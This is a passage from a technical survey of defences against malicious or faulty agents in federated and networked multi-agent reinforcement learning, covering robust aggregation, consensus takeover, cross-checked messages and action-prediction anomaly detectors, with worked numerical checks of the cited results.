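3. After training, every policy proposes an action in the current state, and the action with the most votes wins. If actions are continuous, such as a force, the system takes the geometric median of the proposals.

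With five groups, FedPG-BR's return on CartPole under attack recovered to 500. On the inverted pendulum with random actions, the trimmed mean's return rose from 152.7 to 1,000. The defence also worked on CartPole with 40% malicious agents, with three or seven groups, and with up to 90 agents in total. When all agents were honest, it did about as well as plain averaging.

It still needs a robust rule at both levels. Plain averaging within the groups remained vulnerable, as did combining continuous actions with a mean or a trimmed mean.

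### What the two theorems certify

The first theorem covers discrete actions. Suppose that without an attack, action $x$ would get the most votes, $v(x)$, and action $y$ the second most, $v(y)$. Ties go to whichever action comes first in a fixed list. The vote still chooses $x$ if the number of malicious agents $f$ satisfies

$$f\le\left\lfloor\frac{v(x)-v(y)-\mathbb 1[y<x]}{2}\right\rfloor ,$$

where $\mathbb 1[y<x]$ is 1 if $y$ comes before $x$ in the list and 0 otherwise. The proof is a counting argument. One malicious agent can spoil at most one group, and one spoiled group can move at most one vote from $x$ to $y$, which reduces the lead by two.

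With five groups and two possible actions, this gives:

| Votes without an attack | Malicious agents the theorem tolerates |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 |

The theorem therefore certifies even a unanimous vote against only two malicious agents, but the experiments had nine. Tolerating nine requires a lead of at least 18 votes, so the 30 agents would have to form at least 18 groups, with fewer than two agents in each on average. With $m$ agents per group, the theorem cannot tolerate a malicious share above $1/(2m)$, which is 8.3% for groups of six.

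The theorem is so cautious because it does not use the aggregation rule and treats any group with a malicious agent as lost. If nine malicious agents are randomly assigned to five groups of six, there is a 97% probability that at least four groups contain at least one of them. The policies from those groups would all be lost by the theorem's standard, yet the measured return was 500. Either the aggregation rule must have protected enough of the groups, or the policies must have made their errors in different states, where the other policies could outvote them.

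The first explanation is a bit puzzling, since the same rule failed when all 30 agents trained together with the same malicious share. Uneven groups may partly explain the difference. In a random split, on average, two groups would have no more than one malicious agent each. Measuring each group's policy separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

The second theorem covers continuous actions. With $G$ groups and $f<G/2$ malicious agents, an attack can move the chosen action by at most

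$$\frac{2w(G-f)}{G-2f},$$

where $w$ is the largest distance, before the attack, between any one policy's proposal and the chosen action. For five groups, the limit is $2.7w$ with one malicious agent and $6w$ with two. If five steering policies all lie within 1 degree of the chosen angle, two malicious agents can change it by at most 6 degrees. If one honest policy is 10 degrees off, the limit is 60 degrees, which is hardly a guarantee.

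Both theorems apply to one state at a time. An episode of CartPole can have 500 steps. If the vote is narrow at any of them, an attack could change the action and lead to states the policies would otherwise have avoided. The theorems show that the attack doesn't change the chosen action, or doesn't change it much, but they don't show that the action is good.

### What voting costs

Each agent still trains one policy, so its work per round doesn't increase. But each policy now learns from six agents instead of 30. By the formula for FedPG-BR without bad agents, each agent would need about 2.9 times as many episodes to reach the same accuracy. This slowdown might not appear in the experiments, because both CartPole and the inverted pendulum have a maximum return, and a slower learner can still reach it by the end of training.

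The deployed system must also store five networks and run all of them for every action. With FedPG-BR, the server must run its own episodes for five policies instead of one.

The defence does not identify which agents are malicious. A group whose policy often loses the vote could be suspected, but in a group of six with two malicious agents, suspicion would also fall on the four honest ones. An honest group might also lose many votes if its environments were unusual.

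### A 2026 test of the vote

No one seems to have independently replicated the drop to 101.4 yet. In *When to Intervene?*, Zheng and Chen (2026) tested the voting defence with a different attack. Ten of their 30 agents were malicious, with exactly two in each of the five groups. The attackers did not know the aggregation rule or see other agents' updates. The attack shows that updates can look ordinary to a filter in a single round and still spoil the policy.

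The table gives the average loss of return over three runs. A negative number means that the policy did better under attack.

| Rule | LunarLander, one policy | LunarLander, five voting | Acrobot, one policy | Acrobot, five voting | CartPole, one policy | CartPole, five voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −57 | 80 | 351 | 121 | 2 | 3 |
| FedPG-BR | 288 | 219 | 71 | 195 | 114 | 111 |
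| Median | 434 | 176 | 285 | 151 | 43 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 | 174 | 313 | 324 | 6 | 66 |

(In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm, and returns range from −500 to 0.)

Voting reduced the loss in seven of the twelve comparisons, but it helped on all three tasks only when the groups used the median. When they used FedPG-BR, large losses remained on every task even though each group had four honest agents and two malicious ones, so an honest majority in every group was not enough. This also goes against the impression from the 2025 experiments that the defence resists any attack as long as the rule within the groups is robust.

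The individual numbers are much less certain. The average loss of 219 for FedPG-BR on LunarLander comes from three runs that lost 137, 148 and 371, and one of the three CartPole runs lost nothing. Each loss is also measured against the same rule without an attack, so a rule that already learns poorly can lose less. The trimmed mean was at a further disadvantage because the server removed too few values, one from each end in groups with two malicious agents and five from each end when ten of the 30 agents were malicious.

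### Keeping a record of each agent

Zheng and Chen also tested on LunarLander whether evidence from many rounds exposes persistent attackers. Their first detector compares the direction of each update with the median in every round. The second accumulates evidence from past rejections. Under criteria they set in advance, a detector passed only if it kept both the median loss and the largest loss below 49.7 and if training without an attack retained at least 90% of its normal return.

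| Loss of return | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added detector | 148 | 137 | 371 |
| Direction check in each round | 49 | 154 | 90 |
| Accumulated evidence | below 0 | 38 | 82 |

The direction check gave malicious agents higher suspicion scores on average (0.586 against 0.215), but it rejected only about a third of their updates, and the rest were enough to do damage.

Accumulating evidence raised the share of malicious updates rejected to about 98%, which is some of the best evidence that a record of past behaviour helps. But the detector also rejected between 23% and 32% of honest updates. With ten malicious and 20 honest agents, it would make about ten correct rejections per round and five or six wrong ones. If only one of the 30 agents were malicious and the rates stayed the same, it would make about one correct rejection per round and between six and nine wrong ones.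 A server could use this detector to limit harm, but its rejections would be a poor basis for expelling agents.

The detector failed two of the criteria. Its largest loss was 82, and without an attack, training reached only 88.6% of its normal return. Some of the remaining loss under attack may therefore come from discarding honest updates rather than from malicious updates that passed the filter.

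Zheng and Chen suggest monitoring what agents do in particular states as well, but agents would then have to give up some privacy or report on themselves. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) describes a design for local power grids that relies on each agent to send, with its update, its recent average reward and a score for how well it detects attacks. These figures might expose a fault, but an attacker could falsify them.

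### When errors fade instead of adding up

Robustness to fully informed attackers can be proved in simpler settings. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) allows malicious agents to collude and to know the environment, the algorithm and every agent's data. As in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, the agents learn a table of action values and average many samples before sending each message. The server puts the agents into buckets, averages the messages in each bucket and takes the median of those averages instead of a trimmed mean.

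Small errors cannot accumulate without limit here, because Q-learning discounts future values. Let $e$ be the largest error in the table, $W$ the largest error in the server's combined estimate for a round, and $\eta$ the step size. Then

$$e_{\text{new}}\le\big(1-\eta(1-\gamma)\big)\,e_{\text{old}}+\eta W .$$

Each round removes a fixed share of the old error before adding new error, so the total settles at no more than $W/(1-\gamma)$, where $W$ is the error added in a single round and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is $10W$, however long the attack lasts. Policy gradient methods with neural networks have no comparable guarantee.

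With $K$ agents, a malicious share $\alpha$ and $T$ samples per agent for each entry, the final error is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}+\frac{\sqrt\alpha}{\sqrt T},$$

ignoring logarithms and the discount factor. The second term is larger as soon as there is more than one malicious agent, so the benefit of adding honest agents runs out quickly.

The conditions are also much stricter than requiring an honest majority. Fewer than one in 16 agents may be malicious, and every agent must be able to sample every action in every state, as in a simulator. Maity and Mitra ran simulations with 10 states, five actions and up to 1,000 agents, but with those settings their condition requires at least 1,299 agents even if all of them are honest. With 10% of 1,000 agents malicious, their formula gives 1,449 buckets, more than there are agents, so the simulations must have used a different number.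 The malicious agents in the simulations also sent only huge constant errors, which are an easy case for a median.

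## Networks of agents without a central server

A server that combines updates is a single point of failure, because whoever controls it controls the joint policy. Without a server, no participant sees all the updates, so each agent has to decide on its own how much to trust each neighbour's message.

### How one agent can take over the network

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, analysed a version of the networked method of Zhang and colleagues, whose agents try to maximise the average of their private rewards. Besides its critic $V$, with parameters $v^i$, each agent $i$ keeps a reward model with parameters $\lambda^i$, which estimates the team's average reward. At each step, it does the following:

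1. It moves its reward model towards the private reward $r^i$ it has just received.
2. It computes how much better or worse the step went than its critic predicted, $\delta^i=r^i+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state, and adjusts the critic accordingly.
3. It computes the same error with the estimated team reward in place of $r^i$, and uses this to update its policy.
4. It sends the adjusted $v^i$ and $\lambda^i$ to its neighbours, and replaces its own with a weighted average of all the versions it now has.

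The first two steps pull each agent towards its own reward. Averaging balances these pulls, so all agents settle on parameters that reflect the team's average.

The adversary in the analysis does not average its parameters with those of its neighbours. It keeps learning from its own reward, which it may falsify, and sends the same parameters to all its neighbours. Figura and colleagues prove that every agent's critic and reward model then converge to what the adversary would learn from its reward alone. The policies converge to a local optimum for the adversary's objective, apart from an error that depends on how well the models fit. The proof covers linear models and exactly one adversary.

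No other agent influences the adversary's parameters, so they converge to values determined by its own reward. Averaging drives the differences between agents to zero, so all the other agents must converge to the same values.

Suppose five agents share one parameter and weight all versions equally. Four agents' private rewards imply a value of 2, and the adversary's implies 10. If the adversary averaged like the others, all five would settle at 3.6. If it doesn't average, it stays at 10, and the gap between it and the others shrinks by a fifth in every round. After 20 rounds of averaging alone, the honest agents hold 9.9. If each honest agent also moves 1% of the way back towards 2 in every round, they still settle at 9.7. The proof requires the learning steps to shrink over time, so even this small pull towards 2 disappears.

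A fault could have the same effect. An agent whose receiver breaks would keep learning from its own reward and sending out its parameters, and the other agents would end up optimizing for that one agent's reward.

Figura and colleagues simulated the attack with five agents on a 6 × 6 grid, using neural networks instead of linear models. Each agent's reward fell with its distance from its target cell and with collisions, and all the agents could communicate with each other. After 200 episodes without an adversary, all five agents reached their targets, but with one adversary, only the adversary reached its target. The adversary's reward depended on its own position and on avoiding collisions, so the other agents had no reason to move except to keep out of its way.

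The agents' parameters converge to a common value with or without an adversary, so agreement does not show that every agent is honest. In the simulation, the reward estimates also converged in both cases, though more slowly under attack. An honest agent may observe that its own return is poor, but this can also happen without an adversary, because the best joint policy may lower one agent's reward to raise the others'. The agent cannot check its estimate of the team's reward, because it never observes the other agents' rewards.

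The takeover leaves evidence early on. In the example with five agents, every agent should hold 3.6 after the first averaging step. The honest agents' next messages will be close to 3.6, while the adversary's will still be close to 10. An agent that knows what its neighbours received could therefore spot the one that doesn't average. After 20 rounds, the honest and adversarial messages differ by only 0.1, so a monitor that waits for the network to settle has almost nothing left to detect. Figura and colleagues did not test such a check, which in a sparse network would require agents to pass on the messages they receive.

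### Discarding the highest and lowest values

The simplest defence is a local version of the trimmed mean. For each parameter, an agent discards the $H$ largest and $H$ smallest values from its neighbours and averages the rest with its own, where $H$ is the number of bad agents it wants to tolerate. Suppose an agent holds 6, its four honest neighbours send 2, 4, 6 and 12, and a fifth neighbour is bad. The average of the five honest values is 6. With $H=1$:

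| Bad neighbour sends | Agent discards | Agent averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 and 50 | 4, 6, 12 and its own 6 | 7 |
| −50 | −50 and 12 | 2, 4, 6 and its own 6 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 2 and 12 | 4, 6, 11 and its own 6 | 6.75 |

The result stays between 4.5 and 7 whatever the bad neighbour sends. With a plain average, a message of 50 would change the result to 13.3. The rule limits the bad neighbour's influence without identifying which neighbour is bad, and in the last row it discards two honest values and keeps the bad one.

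Private rewards are a particular problem for trimming, because the neighbour that sent 12 may earn more from the current policy than the others. If the agent regularly discards that neighbour's values, the team's average no longer includes its reward. This happens even without a bad agent, since trimming the four honest neighbours' values would give 5.3 instead of 6. If a bad agent sends 11, an honest agent with a different private reward might also send 11. Nobody else can see the reward, so the value alone is not evidence against the sender.

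*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which trimming fails more seriously. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another, and each state occurs half the time. They estimate the average reward with two parameters, a base value and the change from the first state to the second. The correct values are 2 and −4, but a Byzantine agent always sends 5 and −10. In the simulation, the honest agents' estimate for the first state rose above 3, the highest reward any of them receives.

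Working through the updates with small learning steps gives an estimate of 3.5. The bad base value is the highest, so the lowest honest one is discarded with it, and the base value drifts up. The second parameter drifts down for the opposite reason. The estimate for the second state is then too low for the agents whose base values are kept, and their learning steps correct this by raising the base value further. The resulting combination of parameters is wrong, although each looks reasonable on its own.

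Trimming also requires a well-connected network. If two groups of honest agents have too few links between them, each may discard the other's values, and they never agree. The usual requirement is that the network is $(2H+1)$-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $2H+1$ or more neighbours outside its group. Every agent then has at least $2H+1$ neighbours, and if at most $H$ of them are bad, at least $H+1$ are honest. The whole network needs at least $4H+1$ agents, which is five for $H=1$, so the example with four agents is one too small. Adding a fourth honest agent with rewards of 4 and 0 would fix that, but the estimate for the first state would still settle at 4, while the true average is 2.5.

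Lee and Panagou (2026) point out in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that checking this condition is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. An operator may therefore be unable to tell whether the guarantee applies.

### Reducing each message to one number

The method that Figura, Lin and colleagues propose instead uses the structure of a linear model. In such a model, the critic's estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state, $\phi$, and every agent computes the same features. An honest learning step changes the parameters only in the direction of $\phi$, by an amount that depends on the agent's prediction error. Agent $i$ can therefore estimate the error behind neighbour $j$'s message $\tilde v^j$ as

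$$\epsilon^{ij}=\frac{\phi^{\top}(\tilde v^{j}-v^{i})}{\alpha\lVert\phi\rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The estimate is exact if both agents started the step with the same parameters. Agent $i$ then trims the largest and smallest errors, averages the rest and takes one learning step with the result.

A bad agent can still send any vector, but the method uses only one number from it, so the agent can no longer push two parameters in opposite directions at once. In the example with three honest agents, this should lower the estimate for the first state from 3.5 to 2.5. The true average is 2, so some bias remains, but the estimate is back within the range of honest rewards.

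Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to a common, bounded value if each honest agent has at most $H$ Byzantine neighbours and the network is $(2H+1)$-robust. If the Byzantine agents' policies also eventually stop changing, the honest agents' policies end up near a local optimum for their own average reward. This optimum takes the Byzantine agents' actions as given, so the honest agents learn to do their best in an environment where Byzantine agents may still be causing harm.

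The method assumes that nobody can identify the bad agents, and it only limits their influence. But it discards the part of each message that does not lie along $\phi$, which could be useful for detection because an honest learning step cannot produce it once the honest agents agree. Recording that part for each neighbour might expose careless attackers and many faults, though an informed attacker could evade this check by keeping its messages along $\phi$.

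The method protects neural networks less completely. When Lee and Panagou tested it as a baseline, they followed the original implementation and applied ordinary trimming to the hidden layers, so bad agents can still manipulate the parameters in those layers one by one.

### Copying the most central neighbour

Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, avoid mixing parameters from different messages. Each agent takes the medoid, which is the one vector in its neighbourhood (its own included) with the smallest total distance to the others. Their softer version averages all the vectors but gives vector $i$ a weight proportional to

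$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\Big).$$

A small $T$ makes this almost the same as the medoid, and a large $T$ almost the same as a plain average.

Both rules require more healthy agents than attacked ones in each neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. An agent with one attacked neighbour therefore needs at least one healthy neighbour. Under attack, the rules guarantee only that the result stays bounded, however extreme the bad vectors are. Bhowmick and colleagues also prove convergence, but only for a network without an adversary.

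The experiments tested the rules on HalfCheetah and the inverted pendulum with eight agents, each in a separate environment. Without an attack, agents using the soft medoid earned the highest average reward on both tasks, ahead of those using plain averaging, the median or no cooperation. The paper's attacks target averaging and the median, so they are a weak test of the soft medoid against an attacker that knows it is in use.

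The network in the experiment was also very sparse, and four of the eight agents had only one neighbour. An agent's own vector and its single neighbour's have the same total distance, so the soft medoid gives each a weight of one half at any temperature. These four agents were therefore only averaging, and would have had no protection against a bad neighbour. The attacked agent's one neighbour had a second, healthy neighbour, so the test stayed within the conditions of the theorem.

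Copying a central vector, such as the medoid, suits agents that do similar tasks separately. It suits the consensus method less well, because that method aims to average all agents' private rewards. If five honest agents hold the values 2, 4, 6, 6 and 30, the average is 9.6 but the medoid is 6, and it would still be 6 if the last agent held 300. The medoid is also always a single agent's vector, so not being chosen is no evidence that an agent is faulty or malicious.

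### Agreement in place of a server

A bad agent can also send different values to different neighbours. In the trimming example, it could send 50 to one honest agent and −50 to another with the same honest neighbours. Both agents start at 6, but after one round they hold 7 and 4.5. If this continues, honest agents may end up with different policies, and each will compute gradients for a policy that the others are not using.

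Jordan and colleagues address this in DecByzPG, the decentralised version of their server-based ByzPG. The agents work in separate, identical environments, and each one does the server's job for itself:

1. Every agent plays a batch of episodes and sends its gradient estimate to every other agent. A shared random seed tells them all whether to use a large or a small batch.
2. Every agent combines the gradients with a robust rule and updates its own copy of the policy. The copies may now differ, because bad agents may have sent inconsistent gradients.
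3. The agents exchange their updated parameters. Each one applies minimum-diameter averaging to them, keeping more than three quarters of the agents. They repeat this exchange several times.

Each repetition of the agreement procedure at least halves the largest distance within a large group of honest agents. Ten repetitions would reduce a gap of 2.5 to about 0.002. The honest agents' average may shift, but by no more than a fixed multiple of the initial spread.

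Minimum-diameter averaging requires fewer than a quarter of the agents to be bad, whereas ByzPG tolerates almost half. In each repetition, every agent has to send a full set of parameters to every other agent, which takes 156 messages with 13 agents. The method is also slow in large groups. Jordan and colleagues mention a faster alternative, in which each agent averages the vectors closest to its own, but it only works if fewer than a fifth of the agents are bad.

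The cost in episodes also rises. To bring the length of the gradient below $\epsilon$, each of $K$ agents needs episodes of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt\alpha}{\epsilon^{4}}\Big(\alpha+\frac1K\Big)+\frac{1}{\epsilon^{3}}\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{K}}+\frac1K\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the share of bad agents. The second part is the same as for ByzPG, and the first is the price of removing the server. However many agents join, that price never falls below $\alpha^{3/2}/\epsilon^4$ if the share of bad agents stays the same. With three bad agents out of 13 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 1.7 times as many episodes per agent as training alone, ignoring constants. So the theorem by itself is no argument for joining such a group.

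The experiments are more encouraging. Jordan and colleagues trained 13 agents, three of them bad, on CartPole and LunarLander. The bad agents acted at random, sent large noise, or sent gradients that brought the average close to zero. In every case, DecByzPG learned faster than a single agent and nearly as well as an unprotected group that was not under attack. But none of the three attacks was designed to send different messages to different agents, so the experiments barely test the agreement step.

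Random actions barely affected the unprotected group on CartPole, although they had stopped unprotected methods from learning in Fan and colleagues' tests. The smaller share of bad agents (23% instead of 30%) and the different learning algorithm may both help explain the difference. On LunarLander, random actions did make the unprotected group fail.

DecByzPG limits the influence of malicious or faulty agents but doesn't identify them. It avoids the problem of private rewards by assuming that all agents have the same task, so it can't replace the consensus method in a network where rewards differ.

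### Corrupted links between honest agents

Sometimes the fault is in the communication between agents rather than in the agents themselves. In their September 2026 paper, Lee and Panagou assume that every agent follows the protocol but an attacker can alter or drop up to $F$ transmissions per time step across the whole network. Their method, FRAC-MARL, adds a second round of messages to the consensus method. Each agent first sends its parameters to its neighbours, then forwards the messages it has received. An agent therefore gets several copies of the same message by different routes, and accepts it only if enough copies are identical.

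If two agents have $r$ routes between them (a direct link or a shared neighbour each count as one), at least $r-F$ correct copies of a message arrive. An attacker can produce at most $F$ copies of a false version. If $r>2F$, a receiving agent that accepts only messages with at least $r-F$ matching copies will always accept the correct message and reject false ones. For $F=1$, three routes are enough, since at least two correct copies and at most one false copy arrive.

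Every pair of agents must have either at least $r$ routes or at most $r-2F-1$. Otherwise an attack could make one agent accept a message while the other rejects the reply, and one-sided averaging would bias the result. The pairs with at least $r$ routes must also connect the whole network. An operator can check both conditions quickly, but not $(2H+1)$-robustness.

Under these conditions, Lee and Panagou prove that the critics and reward models converge to exactly the same values as without an attack. The trimming methods only guarantee a result near those values. The proof again covers linear models.

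The price is a dense network. Lee and Panagou construct suitable networks by connecting $r$ core agents to everyone. For ten agents, which have 45 possible links, this gives:

| Corrupted transmissions per step ($F$) | Routes needed | Identical copies needed | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 35 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 45 |

The last row applies even to a single faulty link, because a link that corrupts messages in both directions and in both rounds counts as four transmissions. To tolerate one such link, the theorem would require each of the ten agents to communicate directly with every other. Where agents can manage cryptographic keys, digital signatures would be a less demanding way to expose altered messages.

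Lee and Panagou tested the method with neural networks on ten agents that had to form a circle around a landmark. They trained for 10,000 episodes with five random seeds, and corrupted one or two transmissions by adding a positive offset to the parameters. FRAC-MARL earned as much reward as the consensus method did without an attack, while trimming and the projection method settled at lower rewards. Some of that loss may come from discarding honest agents' private rewards rather than from the attack, and running both defences without an attack would have shown how much.

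Of the methods in this section, cross-checking comes closest to finding the source of a problem. If one copy of a message differs from the rest, the error must have occurred on the one or two links that copy travelled over. Lee and Panagou use cross-checking only to filter messages, but a monitor could also count the errors on routes through each link to find one that fails repeatedly.

The check is much less useful if the agents themselves can be malicious or faulty. If an agent sent different parameters to different neighbours, the copies wouldn't match, but the receivers couldn't tell whether the sender or an agent that forwarded the message was responsible. An agent that sent the same false parameters to every neighbour would pass the check. The adversary that took over the five-agent grid sent all its neighbours the same parameters, so every copy would match.

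## Finding the culprit when the whole team shares one reward

Checking messages can expose an agent that sends inconsistent parameters, but a bad agent in a cooperative team can do all its damage through its actions. The shared reward then shows that something is wrong, but not which agent is responsible.

### Five curves, one number

Suppose five robots have to lift a table. On each attempt, a robot either lifts or rests, and its single parameter sets the probability that it lifts. The team earns 10 if all five lift. Otherwise it earns 1 for each robot that rests, because resting saves energy. When every robot lifts 90% of the time, the average reward is 6.4.

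Then robot 3's arm jams. Its policy still selects the lift action 90% of the time, but the arm no longer moves, and the average reward falls to 1.4. All five reward curves fall by the same amount because they plot the same number. Under the reward-drop rule of Wan and colleagues, this equal drop would indicate a faulty server, which the team doesn't have.

The gradients don't identify robot 3 as the faulty one either. Before the fault, each robot's true gradient is 0.50 toward lifting. Afterwards, the four healthy robots' gradients are −0.09, because lifting now only wastes energy, and robot 3's is zero, because its choice no longer has any effect. The healthy robots' gradients have changed by 0.59 and robot 3's by 0.50, so a monitor ranking robots by gradient change would put robot 3 last.

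If training continues, the healthy robots learn to rest and the reward rises to 5. By then all five arms stay down, so the faulty robot can't be identified from the robots' movements.

An engineer with a simulator could replace one robot at a time with a working copy saved before the fault. Just after the fault, replacing robot 3 brings the average reward back to 6.4, while replacing any other robot leaves it at 1.4, so robot 3 is the culprit. The test stops working once the healthy robots have adapted, because replacing any of the five then lowers the reward from 5 to 4.1.

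### Predicting a teammate's next action

Each agent takes its own actions, even when the team shares one reward. A monitor with access to robot 3's policy could calculate that the robot should rest in one attempt out of ten, so three rests in a row would have a probability of only 0.1%. But a teammate usually has no access to another agent's policy or observations, so it has to learn to predict that agent's actions.

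Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), proposed that each agent run a predictor for every teammate. The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. From the agent's own observations and actions so far, it computes the probability $p_t(a)$ that the teammate will take each possible action $a$. The agent then compares this prediction with the action $a_t$ that the teammate takes, and averages the result over the last $w$ steps:

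$$c_t=\frac1w\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t}\log\frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)} .$$

If this normality score falls below a threshold, the agent flags the teammate.

For example, if the predicted probabilities of three actions are 60%, 30% and 10%, the actions score 0, −0.69 and −1.79. Dividing by the largest probability means that a teammate isn't penalised for being hard to predict. If five actions are equally likely, each scores 0. However, the rule also can't flag an agent for being too predictable. In the three-action example, an agent that always takes the most likely action scores 0, while a normal agent would average −0.39.

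According to the abstract, the predictors train during cooperative learning. In the experiments, however, the team learned its policies first, and the predictors then trained for 20,000 episodes with those policies fixed.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four environments. Two were battles in the video game StarCraft II, with teams of five and ten. The others were Tag, in which three agents hunt one prey, and a foraging task in which five agents collect food on a grid. One of the two attacks controlled an agent's actions with a policy trained to minimise the team's reward. The other altered the agent's observations to mislead it into harmful actions. The table gives the AUC over 400 episodes per attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

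| | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents | Tag | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on actions | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Attack on observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

In the larger StarCraft battle, where episodes last up to 150 steps, both attacks triggered an alarm in under 10 steps on average, and in about 20 steps or less if they began partway through an episode, with a false positive rate close to zero. Detection took a larger share of the episode in Tag, where episodes last 25 steps. Tag has only five actions, and the hunters' first moves are nearly random, so even a hostile agent looks normal at first.

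The false positive rate here is the share of normal episodes with at least one alarm. The experiments chose one agent as the possible victim and scored its teammates' alarms. In deployment, nobody knows which agent to watch, so every agent must be watched. A team of ten has 90 observer-teammate pairs, compared with nine when only one agent is watched. If each pair independently raised a false alarm in 0.1% of episodes, the false positive rate would be 0.9% for one watched agent but 8.6% for the whole team.

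### An attacker that tries to look normal

Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers that know the detector. At each step, the attacker's reward is

$$-R_t+\sum_i \lambda_i\,\log\frac{p^i_t(a_t)}{\max_a p^i_t(a)},$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward and $p^i_t$ is teammate $i$'s prediction. A larger $\lambda_i$ makes the attacker more cautious, because it loses more for actions that teammate $i$ doesn't expect.

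In three of the environments, attackers had to do much less damage to become hard to detect. In foraging, however, one attacker did as much damage as the unconstrained attack, and the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents' observations have too little in common for the agents to predict each other well, or because the task needs such precise coordination that a small deviation ruins it.

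They also prove a limit on the damage from attacks whose expected score never falls below the threshold. Every such attack also satisfies a looser condition on its discounted total score, so none can do more harm than the most damaging attack under that condition. A defender could therefore calculate the worst case by finding that attack. But the experiments had to search for it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and if the search misses a more damaging attack, the calculated limit is too low.

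### Continuous actions and a running total

Many robots choose continuous actions, such as the force on each joint. The 2023 detector could handle these only by dividing each dimension into intervals, and its predictor needs one output for each combination of intervals. With three intervals for each of nine dimensions, that is 19,683 outputs.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of probabilities with a Gaussian distribution. The predictor outputs the expected action $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the action varies in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Nine dimensions then need only 54 outputs. The score becomes

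$$z=-\tfrac12(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

If the Gaussian prediction is right, $z$ has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$ for $d$ dimensions in every state, so the detector has a fixed standard of normal behaviour. In the experiments, normal agents' average scores were within 2% of the predicted values.

The detector then uses CUSUM, a classic method that adds up small deviations over time. For scores that are too low, it computes

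$$C_t=\max\Big\{0,\;C_{t-1}+\frac{m-z_t}{s}-w\Big\},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the expected mean and standard deviation, and $w$ is now an allowance for normal variation. It keeps a second total for scores that are too high, so an agent can also trigger an alarm by being too predictable. With four dimensions, for instance, $m$ is −2 and $s$ is 1.41. If a faulty agent's scores average −5 and $w$ is 0.5, the total rises by about 1.6 per step and passes a threshold of 8 in five steps. A normal agent's total keeps returning to zero.

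The test environments were Multiwalker, where five robots carry a package; Tag; World Comm, a chase game; and Pistonball, where ten pistons move a ball. The table gives the average team reward, with the detector's AUC in brackets.

| | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −12.7 | 101.8 | 37.6 | 228.6 |
| Trained to minimise reward | −107.6 (0.996) | 64.9 (0.993) | 26.7 (0.995) | 83.1 (0.999) |
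| Random actions | −75.6 (0.995) | 68.1 (0.843) | 30.4 (0.677) | 202.1 (0.997) |
| Small changes to normal actions | −42.7 (0.674) | 90.4 (0.653) | 34.7 (0.884) | 215.1 (0.581) |
| Knows the detector, less cautious | −96.9 (0.929) | 65.1 (0.988) | 27.8 (0.992) | 95.5 (0.907) |
| Knows the detector, more cautious | −89.6 (0.954) | 69.2 (0.968) | 30.1 (0.912) | 139.3 (0.876) |

The detector performed well against informed attackers, even though they could observe the scores their teammates computed. It usually caught the most damaging attacks within five steps, with a very low false positive rate. The average delay excludes missed attacks, whereas the 2023 figures count a missed attack as lasting until the end of the episode, so the two sets of delays aren't comparable.

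Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, but their results table doesn't quite support this. In World Comm, random actions were detected with an AUC of only 0.677. They call the resulting loss negligible, but the reward fell by 7.2, about two thirds of the loss from the most damaging attack. In Multiwalker, small changes to normal actions were detected with an AUC of 0.674 and caused about a third of the worst attack's damage. The result for random actions is the most relevant to detecting faults, because a broken agent may well act at random.

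Detection also depends on the settings. In Multiwalker, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 1 reduced the AUC for random actions from 0.99 to 0.55. Treating the dimensions as independent reduced it to 0.73, because normal agents coordinate their joints and random ones don't. An operator would have to choose these settings without knowing what the attack or fault will look like.

A comparison detector, in which each agent monitored only its own observations for anything unusual, had an AUC between 0.5 and 0.61 and had no way to identify the culprit. The action detector also worked when two agents were compromised at once. Its AUC was at least 0.98 in the two environments tested, counting a detection only if it flagged both agents.

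Neither paper reports how often the detector flags a healthy teammate during an attack. In the table-lifting example, the healthy robots change their policies in response to the jammed arm. Agents with fixed policies can also behave unusually when a bad teammate leads them into unfamiliar situations. Without that false-positive rate, the high AUCs are good evidence that the method detects an attack but weaker evidence that it flags only the right agent.

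### Judging sequences instead of single steps

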